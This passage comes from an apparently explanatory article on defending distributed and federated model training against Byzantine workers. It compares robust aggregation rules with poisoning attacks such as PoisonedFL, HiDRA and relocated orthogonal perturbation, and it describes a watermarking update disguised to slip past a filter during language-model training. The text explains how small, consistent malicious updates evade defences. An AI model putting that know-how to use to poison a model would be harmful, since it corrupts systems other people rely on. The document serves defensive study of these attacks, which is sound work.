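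A memoryless rule could instead reduce σ with larger batches, but Dorfman and colleagues calculate that each worker's batch would have to grow in proportion to the total number of steps T. The computation per worker would then grow as T² rather than T.

### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to average its own gradients over time. At every step, worker i does the following:

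1. It computes a gradient gᵢ on fresh data.
2. It updates a running average, mᵢ = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · (previous mᵢ).
3. It sends mᵢ to the server in place of gᵢ.

The server then applies a robust rule to the n vectors it receives and updates the model with the result. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Worker identity now matters, because each honest worker averages only its own gradients.

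If the true gradient stays about constant, the noise in mᵢ settles at σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). A constant shift does not shrink at all, because the average of a constant is the same constant. The table shows what happens to a Byzantine worker that follows the procedure but shifts every gradient by 0.5σ:

| β | Steps averaged, roughly | Noise in an honest worker's vector | Shift in the Byzantine worker's vector | Shift divided by noise |
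|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00σ | 0.5σ | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 0.5σ | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 0.5σ | 7.1 |

With β = 0.99, the shift is seven standard deviations from the honest mean, so a robust rule can recognise it. Byzantine workers can depart from the procedure and send a vector with a smaller shift, but to stay within one standard deviation they must now limit the shift to 0.07σ instead of 1σ. Because the excess loss depends on the square of the bias, this reduces the damage by a factor of about 200.

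The averaging has a cost. Some of the gradients in mᵢ come from older versions of the model, so a long average is accurate only if the model changes slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore lower the learning rate and 1 − β together, both in proportion to 1/√T for a run of T steps. They prove that the average squared length of the true gradient over the run is then at most of the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

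which goes to zero as T grows. The permanent error of the memoryless rules is gone, but Byzantine workers still slow training down. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the last bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the bound requires 11 times as many steps for the same accuracy.

Momentum reduces only the noise from random sampling. If two workers' data differ permanently, their gradients differ in the same way at every step, and averaging over time does not remove that difference.

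### Centred clipping

The theorem on momentum requires a rule whose squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the honest variance, which most of the classical rules do not satisfy. Karimireddy and colleagues designed one that does, called centred clipping. The server starts from a centre v, normally the aggregate of the previous step, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) · [c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ], where cᵢ = (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

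The server subtracts the centre from each worker's vector, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and moves the centre by the average of the results. No Byzantine worker can move the output by more than τ/n. The rule discards no worker's vector entirely, so it also avoids the loss of uncommon gradients that made the median and Krum fail even without an attacker.

In the seven-worker example, suppose v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5. The five honest workers' differences from v are −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to zero. The server shortens the differences of the two crude outliers, −65 and −10, to −0.5 each. The output is 1.0 − 1.0/7, or about 0.86, close to the honest average of 1.0. If both Byzantine workers send 0.7 instead, the server shortens nothing and the output is the plain average, about 0.91. Clipping limits only large changes, so the defence has to rely on momentum to protect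 against small ones.

Centred clipping takes little computation, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of workers and one round of clipping per step is usually enough. Its proven guarantee is numerically weak. It covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and at that limit the proof's constant of 4,000 permits an error 20 times as long as the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constant, so the practical case for the rule depends on experiments.

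### How much momentum helped in experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. Five workers were Byzantine, except in the tests of inner product manipulation, which used 11. Momentum improved most aggregation rules against most attacks. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and often did nearly as well as training without attackers.

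Özfatura and colleagues repeated the test with almost the same set-up. In their version, the attackers shifted the honest workers' momentum vectors rather than their raw gradients. The table gives the final accuracy they reported under "A Little Is Enough" with five Byzantine workers. Without an effective attack, these models reach roughly 85% to 88% accuracy.

| Rule | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
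|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (τ = 1) | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centred clipping (τ = 0.1) | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

Momentum accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, centred clipping did worse than the trimmed mean. The lower bound would lead us to expect this, since the clipping rule alone retains only its own past outputs. With β = 0.99, even the trimmed mean lost only a few points.

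The protection weakens as the Byzantine share rises. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, centred clipping kept 80% accuracy against 7 Byzantine workers but only 57% against 10. The protection also depends heavily on how the data is split among workers. When they held different mixtures of image classes, accuracy was 81% against 3 Byzantine workers but fell to 31% against 7.

The clipping radius, τ, also has to be chosen carefully. Karimireddy and colleagues found that τ had little effect on their results, but they tested this without momentum. In Özfatura and colleagues' runs on uneven data, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and momentum β = 0.99 failed to train some models properly even with no attacker.

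### Excluding workers that drift

The server can also look for the accumulated drift directly. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called SafeguardSGD, which works as follows:

1. The server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients over a window of steps.
2. It finds a reference worker, one whose sum lies within a set distance of the sums of more than half the workers.
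3. It excludes every worker whose sum lies more than twice that distance from the reference.
4. It updates the model with the plain average of the remaining workers' gradients.

After t steps, an honest worker's summed gradients differ from the reference by an amount proportional to √t, while a constant bias adds a difference proportional to t. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used a shift of 0.3σ per coordinate for the "A Little Is Enough" attack. At that strength, the accumulated shift matches the honest worker's accumulated noise after about 11 steps and is four times as large after about 180. A smaller shift takes longer to detect but does less harm. An attacker who always stays below the threshold can accumulate a bias of order √T over T steps, so the average bias per step falls as 1/√T. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that such an attacker has a negligible effect on the final result.

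The method was tested by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The full version used two windows, one lasting a single pass through the data and the other lasting six. Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
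| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 12.5% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 20.0% | 15.2% |

(Krum's guarantee does not cover 4 Byzantine workers out of 10. With 3 it did better, but still reached only 22% under "A Little Is Enough".)

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the scaled attacks to evade SafeguardSGD. With a factor of 0.6, the server caught no Byzantine worker, yet accuracy fell by little more than two points. This is probably partly because six honest gradients and four reversed ones at 0.6 of their length average to 0.36 of the honest gradient, which still points in the same direction. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the same attack did more damage: accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% under "A Little Is Enough". At 0.7, the server began to catch some of the attackers.

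The proof relies on a stronger assumption about noise than the proof for momentum does. It requires every honest gradient to lie within a fixed distance of the true gradient, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues limit only the variance. They object that this excludes even Gaussian noise, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. The proof still doesn't cover noise with frequent extreme values, which is more likely in language tasks.

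To set the thresholds for exclusion, the experimenters had to run the task on an honest worker beforehand. The method also assumes that all workers draw data from the same source. An honest worker whose data differ from everyone else's has a constant bias of its own, so its sum drifts in proportion to t, as an attacker's does.

### Variance reduction

Variance reduction, which corrects the running average for the age of its gradients, also leaves an attacker less room to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a version of worker momentum with this correction makes the average squared gradient fall as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that another variance-reduction method, designed for rounds with a Byzantine majority, needs batches too large to be practical in deep learning.

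### Attacking the centre of the clipping

Özfatura and colleagues followed their study of momentum with relocated orthogonal perturbation, an attack designed to exploit two weaknesses in centred clipping.

First, the attacker can predict the centre from which clipping measures distances. This centre is the previous aggregate, and anyone who receives the model at each step and knows the learning rate can calculate it from the change in the model. Earlier attacks placed their vectors near the current honest average, which lies some distance from the centre, so clipping weakened them. The new attack places its vectors around the centre, so the server does not shorten them.

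The second weakness is that clipping limits only the length of a difference, not its direction. The attack adds a push perpendicular to the recent direction of training, which looks less suspicious than a reversed gradient. Momentum helps the attack by making successive aggregates similar, so the perpendicular direction changes little and the push stays consistent over time. Once the push enters the aggregate, it also moves the centre for the next step.

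As a result, the malicious vectors looked more normal than the honest ones. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, they had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 to the previous aggregate, while the honest average had only 0.07. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with 5 of 25 workers Byzantine:

| Rule | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (τ = 1) | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
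| Centred clipping (τ = 0.1) | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Centred clipping with τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the best defence against "A Little Is Enough", loses more than 35 points. The attackers in these runs knew the honest gradients, but a version of the attack that used only the previous aggregate was also quite effective.

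These results are consistent with the theorem on momentum, which covers centred clipping only up to 10% Byzantine workers and guarantees a good model only after enough steps with a suitably small learning rate. The attackers did much less damage when there were fewer of them. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, accuracy was 85% with one Byzantine worker out of 25, 80% with two and 66% with three.

The choice of radius may also have helped the attack. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the radius τ in proportion to 1 − β, because momentum brings honest vectors closer together. Under this rule, a radius of 1 at β = 0.9 should become 0.1 at β = 0.99. The table shows 65% accuracy at β = 0.99 with a radius of 0.1, compared with 49% when the radius stays at 1.

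Özfatura and colleagues proposed a defence called sequential centred clipping. The server sorts the workers by how similar their vectors are to the centre and forms small groups that mix similar and dissimilar workers. It then clips the average of one group at a time and moves the centre after each group. Because the server forms the groups partly at random, the attackers cannot predict the centre that will apply to them. With β = 0.9, the defence restored accuracy to near its normal level under all five attacks in the paper. None of these attacks was designed against the new defence, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

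### A push that never changes direction

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, attributed the limited success of some earlier attacks to malicious updates that were inconsistent over time. They examined Fang and colleagues' directed attack, which chooses the most harmful direction afresh at each step. For about the first 1,000 rounds of training on MNIST, only around 10% of the coordinates of the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed sign each round, so the updates largely cancelled each other out and the model recovered.

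In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker chooses a random direction before training starts and never changes it. The direction need not oppose the gradient, because moving a network far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. To help the malicious updates pass the defence, the attacker estimates from past changes in the model how large honest updates are in each coordinate and imitates those sizes. The attacker also checks whether the model is moving in the chosen direction, and reduces the attack's strength if it is not. The attacker doesn't need any honest worker's data or knowledge of the aggregation rule.

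The tests simulated federated learning with 1,200 genuine workers and 240 fake ones, a sixth of the total. A random tenth of the workers took part in each round. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the model got wrong, without and with the attack. FLAME is another robust aggregation rule, and FLDetector looks for workers whose updates are inconsistent over time. Purchase is a set of customer records with 100 classes.

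| Defence | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 2% → 75% | 11% → 74% | 35% → 90% |
| Median | 5% → 86% | 17% → 71% | 34% → 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 2% → 89% | 8% → 54% | 35% → 90% |
| FLAME | 3% → 89% | 12% → 28% | 38% → 80% |
| FLDetector | 5% → 90% | 17% → 99% | 34% → 90% |

Most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models ended up with accuracy close to random guessing. FLDetector's failure shows that keeping a history is not enough if the server checks it for the wrong pattern. FLDetector is designed to catch erratic workers, but the malicious workers in this attack are more consistent than honest ones.

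Xie, Fang and Gong then tried defences designed against PoisonedFL. One flagged workers when the signs in their updates changed too rarely. It caught the original attack, but detection fell to zero once the fake workers reversed more than about 8% of their signs at random in each round. Another looked for workers whose updates were too similar to one another, but it failed once the attackers added enough independent noise. In both cases the adapted attack still did severe damage.

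The main comparison of eight defences did not include worker momentum or centred clipping, so the paper does not show that PoisonedFL defeats them. It also reports no test of a limit on each worker's accumulated sum, as in SafeguardSGD. The adapted attack keeps most of its signs fixed, so a malicious worker's sum would still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If all the workers had similar data, such a check would have a good chance of exposing the attack. But in federated learning, the honest workers' sums would drift too, and workers who take part in only one round in ten accumulate history slowly.

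### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences mostly apply worker momentum to new settings. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* deals with federated learning in which only some workers take part in each round. By chance, Byzantine workers will sometimes form a majority of those present, and no robust rule can then help. The method also uses information from earlier rounds, so inputs from honest workers remain the majority at every aggregation. In tests with 20% Byzantine workers, two averaging methods collapsed when they eventually reached a round with a Byzantine majority.

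Malinovsky and colleagues combine worker momentum with Muon, an optimiser that has done well on language models. Each worker sends its momentum, the server aggregates the vectors robustly, and Muon then rebalances the result so that no single direction in a layer's weights dominates the update. The rebalancing also fixes the size of the step, whatever the attackers send. They tested this on image classifiers and on a 38-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Under attack, their Muon set-up produced better models than ordinary gradient descent with the same robust aggregation. Their guarantee still includes a permanent error when workers hold different data.

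*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) adds a second layer of momentum and variance reduction for workers that compress their messages. The attacks it lists are reversed updates, wrong labels, "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation, all of which predate relocated orthogonal perturbation and PoisonedFL. None of these three defences was designed to counter either newer attack. Sequential centred clipping was designed to counter relocated orthogonal perturbation, but the evidence for it comes mainly from its inventors' own experiments.

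### When the corrupted workers keep changing

All these defences assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training, or at least for long periods. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of workers can be Byzantine at every step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that keep complete records of past steps.

In the 1,000-worker example, records helped because the false low values always came from the same 60 workers. If the attacker can corrupt a fresh random set at each step, every worker sends a low value about once in a hundred steps, just as it would if everyone were honest. The defence then can't distinguish the attack from honest behaviour using the workers' histories, just as it can't using individual steps.

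Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops one worker from posing as another. This does not help if an attacker actually moves between machines, or if faults come and go.

Dorfman and colleagues studied the cases in between, where the set changes only occasionally. A long memory is then a disadvantage, because a worker that has returned to honest behaviour may still be sending an average that includes its earlier false gradients. For a run of T steps, worker momentum uses a window of roughly √T steps and SafeguardSGD one of about T^(5/8). Ignoring constants, those windows are 100 and 316 steps in a run of 10,000.

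Their own method, DynaBRO, needs a window of only about log T steps on average. Workers usually compute gradients on small batches but occasionally, at random, use much larger ones. The server robustly aggregates the gradients for each batch size and weights the rare large batches so that, on average, the result has as little bias as if every batch had been large. The method tolerates on the order of √T changes in the Byzantine set with almost no loss in its guaranteed convergence rate. Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of changes. Like SafeguardSGD, it assumes that noise never exceeds a fixed size.

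SafeguardSGD can also cope with some changes in which workers are Byzantine, if the server regularly readmits every worker and restarts its sums. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' tests, it still performed well against "A Little Is Enough" with restarts every three or six passes through the data. But its guarantee then requires the set of Byzantine workers to stay the same between restarts, and an attacker has no reason to wait for a restart before changing it.

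## Can stronger statistics protect models with billions of parameters?

One defense against attacks that hide in the noise is to keep a record of each worker. Another is to examine the gradients of a single step more thoroughly. The median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, so they miss that the same few workers are slightly low in every coordinate. Rules that examine all the coordinates together can detect this, but the obvious method takes far too much computation for a large model.

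### Small shifts make a long vector

If an attack shifts the output by cσ in each of d coordinates, the error as a whole has length

√(c²σ² + c²σ² + … + c²σ²) = cσ√d

The factor √d is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters and about 31,600 for one with a billion. "A Little Is Enough" can shift the trimmed mean by roughly 0.5σ per coordinate, which gives an error of 500σ in the smaller model and about 15,800σ in the larger.

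*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) divides robust rules into weak and strong by whether the known limit on their bias grows with the dimension d. For weak rules, which include the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, the limit is of order √(f/n) · √d · σ_max, where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction. For strong rules, it is of order √(f/n) · σ_max.

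The robustness coefficient κ* does not depend on d because it compares the bias with the total noise in an honest gradient, which also has a length of about σ√d. But honest noise points in a different direction for each worker, while the malicious gradients all shift the same way. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the malicious gradients are 1σ too low in each. Along the direction of that shift, an honest worker's million random deviations mostly cancel and leave about 1σ, while the malicious deviations all have the same sign and add up to 1,000σ. Such outliers are easy to recognise if the server measures along that direction.

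### How spectral filtering works

Spectral filtering finds a suitable direction from the gradients themselves. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* describes a standard version:

1. The server computes the average of the gradients and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server returns the average and stops.
3. Otherwise, it measures how far each gradient lies from the average along that direction.
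4. It removes each gradient with a probability proportional to this distance, so the furthest one always goes.
5. It returns to step 1 with the remaining gradients, up to 2f times.

The server must find the direction again each round because different Byzantine workers may push in different directions. The threshold is usually 4.5 to 9 times σ_max², since a much lower one would make the server discard honest gradients. To set it, the server needs an estimate of the variance of honest gradients, for example from data it trusts.

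A short calculation shows why this limits the bias. Suppose the f Byzantine gradients survive the filter and move the average by b. They must then lie a distance of bn/f from the honest average, which adds b²(n − f)/f to the variance in that direction. If the threshold is V, this cannot exceed V, so

b ≤ √(V · f / (n − f))

With 20% Byzantine workers and V = 9σ_max², the bias is at most 1.5σ_max. (The full proofs also allow for honest gradients that the filter removes by mistake.)

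The bound doesn't contain the number of parameters, d, but Choudhary and colleagues note that σ_max itself may depend on d. It does when the number of workers, n, is far smaller than d, because each honest worker's noise is then almost perpendicular to the other workers' noise. In the direction of one worker's noise, only that worker is far from the average, at a distance of about σ√d, so the variance in that direction is about dσ²/n. This makes σ_max about σ√(d/n), which is about a seventh of the length of the noise if there are 50 workers.

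In the earlier language-model example, the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 50 and V = 9σ_max², the bias can be up to 1.4 times as long as the true gradient. This is less than the 3.5 times possible under κ* even with an ideal rule, but still enough to reverse the update. With 100 Byzantine workers out of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.32 times, which is too little to reverse the update. Adding workers at a fixed Byzantine share therefore helps a spectral filter, but does not reduce the shift that "A Little Is Enough" causes in a median. These figures assume that the noise is about equally strong in every direction. If most of the noise is concentrated in a few directions, σ_max is larger and the protection is weaker.

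By the same reasoning, the filter can detect an attack only if the shift is large enough. If 10 of 50 workers send the honest average shifted by zσ in every coordinate, the variance along the shift is about 8z² times the largest variance that honest noise produces. At z = 1 the ratio is 8, so the attack would trigger a filter with a threshold of 4.5 but not one with a threshold of 9. At z = 0.2, the strength of Baruch and colleagues' backdoor attack, the ratio is about a third, and no usable threshold would catch it.

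### Divide-and-conquer: sampling the coordinates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made spectral filtering computationally feasible by applying it to a random sample of coordinates. Their divide-and-conquer defence picks 10,000 coordinates, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most within that sample, and scores each gradient by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The server removes the f highest-scoring gradients and averages the rest across all coordinates. It can repeat the procedure with fresh samples and keep only the gradients that pass every time, though the experiments used a single sample. Since the server removes a fixed number of gradients, it needs no score threshold.

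Sampling loses little against an attack that shifts every coordinate, because the shift and the noise shrink in the same proportion. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that any tested attack caused with 20% Byzantine workers who knew all the honest gradients:

| Dataset and model | Best earlier rule | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
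| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an attack specifically against divide-and-conquer, and it did more damage than any other attack on the method. The attacker knew the algorithm but could not predict which coordinates the server would sample. On CIFAR-10, its gradients passed the filter only when they stayed close to the honest ones, which limited the harm. This agrees with the method's theory, in which the filter can separate the two groups if their averages are at least √(6n/f) · σ_max apart, or 5.5σ_max with 20% Byzantine workers. Malicious gradients closer than this may survive, but they move the overall average by at most 1.1σ_max.

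The defence did much worse on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset in which each worker's data differ. Honest gradients point in many directions on this dataset, and an attacker who could see them reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Attackers who could not see them reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

Sampling also has a weakness that these experiments did not test. In a model with a billion parameters, a sample of 10,000 coordinates includes only one in every 100,000. If an attack changes only 1,000 coordinates, the sample has a 99% chance of missing them all. The server then averages the surviving gradients without checking individual coordinates, so the very large changes that El Mhamdi and colleagues hid from Krum would probably get through. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* separately objects that the method considers only one direction, so it can miss malicious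 gradients that do not line up with that direction.

### HiDRA: attacking every chunk

Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. The time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so a million would take nearly five years, and the server must repeat the calculation several times at every training step. Practical versions of the strong rules therefore split each gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately and join the results.

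The HiDRA attack biases every chunk by as much as the filter allows. In each chunk, all the Byzantine workers send the honest average moved backwards by the largest distance that keeps the variance under the threshold, so the filter never starts removing anything. With 20% Byzantine workers and a threshold of 4.5σ_max², that distance is about 4.5σ_max, and it moves the chunk's average by 0.9σ_max.

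The error in one chunk is fairly harmless, but the errors in different chunks are at right angles to each other, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of chunks. A billion parameters make a million chunks, which makes the total error a thousand times the error in one chunk. Splitting the gradient therefore brings back the dependence on √d that the strong rules were supposed to remove.

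Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost under chunked spectral filtering. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Parameters | Attacker sees all honest gradients | Attacker sees only its own workers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
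| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

In several cases, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%. Two earlier attacks, inner product manipulation and the attack on Krum by Fang and colleagues, lowered it by less than 5% in the same set-up. The measured bias matched the predicted bias almost exactly, which is good evidence for the explanation.

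Fewer Byzantine workers could still do serious damage on some tasks. With 5% of workers Byzantine, the attack lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 10% of workers lowered accuracy by just over 20 points, and most of the damage appeared only as the share rose from 10% to 20%.

The server made the attack easier by using the same threshold for every chunk, based on the largest variance in any of them. This let the attacker introduce larger errors in chunks whose gradients varied less. Choudhary and colleagues argue that separate thresholds would not change the analysis, because each would still have to exceed the honest variance in its chunk. The errors would still grow with √d, but they would be smaller. Choudhary and colleagues also say that HiDRA is not meant to be stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect it.

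### Is splitting necessary?

Choudhary and colleagues think the heavy computation is inherent to strong rules. They construct a family of inputs for which any fast strong rule would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance, and they know of no general exact method for finding that direction in fewer than d³ operations.

Filtering takes much less computation when there are few workers, however. A footnote in their paper gives about n²d for approximate methods. Because n gradients can differ from their average in at most n − 1 independent directions, a server can do the filtering exactly using only the distances between pairs of gradients, which Krum computes anyway. For 100 workers and a billion parameters, this takes about 10¹³ multiplications per step, compared with 10²⁷ for a method that scales as d³. HiDRA therefore exposes a weakness in how programmers implemented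 the strong rules, and a run with a few hundred workers could avoid it. With 100,000 workers, even n²d is a lot of computation.

### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, two of whose authors had also worked on HiDRA, answers the attack with a rule called RandEigen. It avoids both the chunks and the fixed threshold:

1. The server multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses a billion numbers to about 2,070 while roughly preserving the distances between gradients.
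2. It finds the direction of greatest variance among the compressed gradients by a fast approximate method.
3. It removes outliers at random, as in ordinary spectral filtering, along with the full-length gradients they came from.
4. It stops when the greatest variance hardly changes from one round to the next, after 2f rounds, or when no more than n − 5f gradients remain.
5. It averages the full-length gradients that are left.

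The running time is almost proportional to n · d. The server can compress a very long gradient one slice at a time and add up the results before filtering. These slices do not help an attacker the way chunks do, because the server still makes one decision about each worker's whole gradient. With fewer than about 2,000 workers, however, comparing the full gradients in pairs takes fewer multiplications than compressing them.

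The next table gives accuracy with and without an attack. In the rows with an attack, 20% of the workers were Byzantine. BERT, a 2018 language model with about 134 million parameters, was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | Plain average | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
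| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| BERT, HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen also withstood the backdoor and targeted attacks in the paper, and it worked with up to a third of the workers Byzantine. It was about 15 times as fast as exact filtering for gradients with 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast for gradients with around 9,000. The timings for BERT are less convincing because three of the times for the older rules match, to the hundredth of a second, those for an MNIST model about 500 times smaller.

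The proof covers a narrower range than the experiments. It assumes that at most one worker in twelve is Byzantine, and that discarding a modest share of the honest gradients would not move their average far in any direction. It then limits the expected bias to

√20 · (2n/f + 2) · σ_max

which is 116σ_max when one worker in twelve is Byzantine. The formula gives an even larger limit when fewer workers are Byzantine, although an operator can always use the figure for one in twelve, since a rule that tolerates more Byzantine workers also tolerates fewer. The best possible bound shrinks with the Byzantine share, so "near-optimal", the paper's description, applies only to how the bound depends on d. The practical case for RandEigen rests on its test results.

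Those tests included no attack designed against RandEigen. HiDRA was designed to stay just under a known threshold in each chunk, and RandEigen uses neither thresholds nor chunks. The paper also explicitly excludes attacks that bias each step only slightly and achieve their goal over many steps, as time-coupled attacks do.

### Tests on language models

Two papers on watermarking have since applied RandEigen to larger language models. A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern in AI-generated text that a model picks up if it trains on the text. Some workers train on watermarked text so that they can later prove their data went into the model, and the server uses RandEigen to remove their updates. These workers count as Byzantine, although they don't want to harm the model.

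In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) fine-tuned models of 160 million and 410 million parameters with 30 workers. When two workers used watermarks, RandEigen removed about 96% of their updates in the 160-million-parameter model. This filtering raised the loss on test data by at most 0.34%, even though about half of the updates it removed came from ordinary workers.

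RandEigen could not distinguish workers with watermarked text from ordinary workers when all of them used similar AI-generated text and the watermark left the text statistically unchanged. About 93% of the updates it removed came from ordinary workers, who made up the same share of the 30 workers, so the filter did no better than chance. The reported rates imply that it discarded about 11 of the 30 updates each time. The n − 5f limit would stop it at roughly that point, which suggests that the stable-variance check did little to end the filtering early. An operator who uses RandEigen may lose about a third of the honest work even when nobody is attacking.

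In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) tested models with up to a billion parameters, but the workers used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With their settings, the workers trained 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million for a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. The server therefore had to filter much shorter gradients than the model's size suggests.

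In both papers, the researchers counted the removed workers separately for each layer, which indicates that the server filtered layer by layer. RandEigen does not require this, and splitting by layer is much less risky than splitting into chunks of 1,000. Equal errors in all 100 layers of a model add up to ten times the error in one layer, compared with a thousand times for a million chunks. But the experiments do not show how RandEigen performs on the full gradient of a model with billions of parameters.

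The 2026 paper also shows that a disguised update can get past the filter. In a method called CamoMark, a watermarking worker adjusts its update until it resembles the updates that ordinary text would produce. With two such workers out of 30, each could detect its watermark in the finished model with a p-value of 0.018. The p-value is the probability of a signal at least that strong in a model that never trained on the watermark. With four such workers, the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Huang and colleagues explain that a small deviation is enough for detection as long as it is consistent, because the signal accumulates from round to round.

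Leaving a detectable trace is much easier than ruining a model or planting a backdoor, so a harmful attack might not work as well as CamoMark. CamoMark's success does confirm that small, consistent changes can accumulate despite a strong aggregation rule. Worker momentum should make these changes easier to filter out, because it reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients but does not shrink a constant push. However, these experiments did not combine momentum with the strong rule.

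## How strong are the attacks under realistic conditions?

Most of the experiments described so far give the attacker between 5% and 48% of the workers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such shares are unrealistic. They concluded that federated learning, as companies run it, is highly robust to untargeted attacks even with simple defences that add little overhead. Two of them had designed the min-max and min-sum attacks a year earlier, and the other two worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its products.

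### The case that federated learning is already robust

Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word, and has about a billion installations. An attacker who wanted to control 25% of them would need 250 million phones. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, or rent a network of hacked ones. Either way, the attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. The same engineers could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of installations, but could probably take over the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a compromised server.

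They therefore set much lower limits. An attacker who breaks into devices and sends arbitrary updates (a gradient attack) can compromise at most 0.01% of the workers. An attacker who only changes the training data on devices (data poisoning) can compromise at most 0.1%, because this requires less access. The limits come from earlier surveys and expert discussions, not from measurements of real attacks.

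Shejwalkar and colleagues also reject the usual assumption that there are 50 to 100 workers and that all of them take part in every round. A system that trains on phones has thousands to billions of workers, and the server picks a small random sample each round. They assume the attacker can't see honest workers' data.

They tested these conditions on three datasets, with data that differed from worker to worker. The data-poisoning attacker gave examples the wrong labels. The gradient attacker trained the model in reverse, to raise its loss, and then scaled the resulting update to get past the aggregation rule. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging:

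| Dataset | Workers | Sampled per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Gradient attack, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
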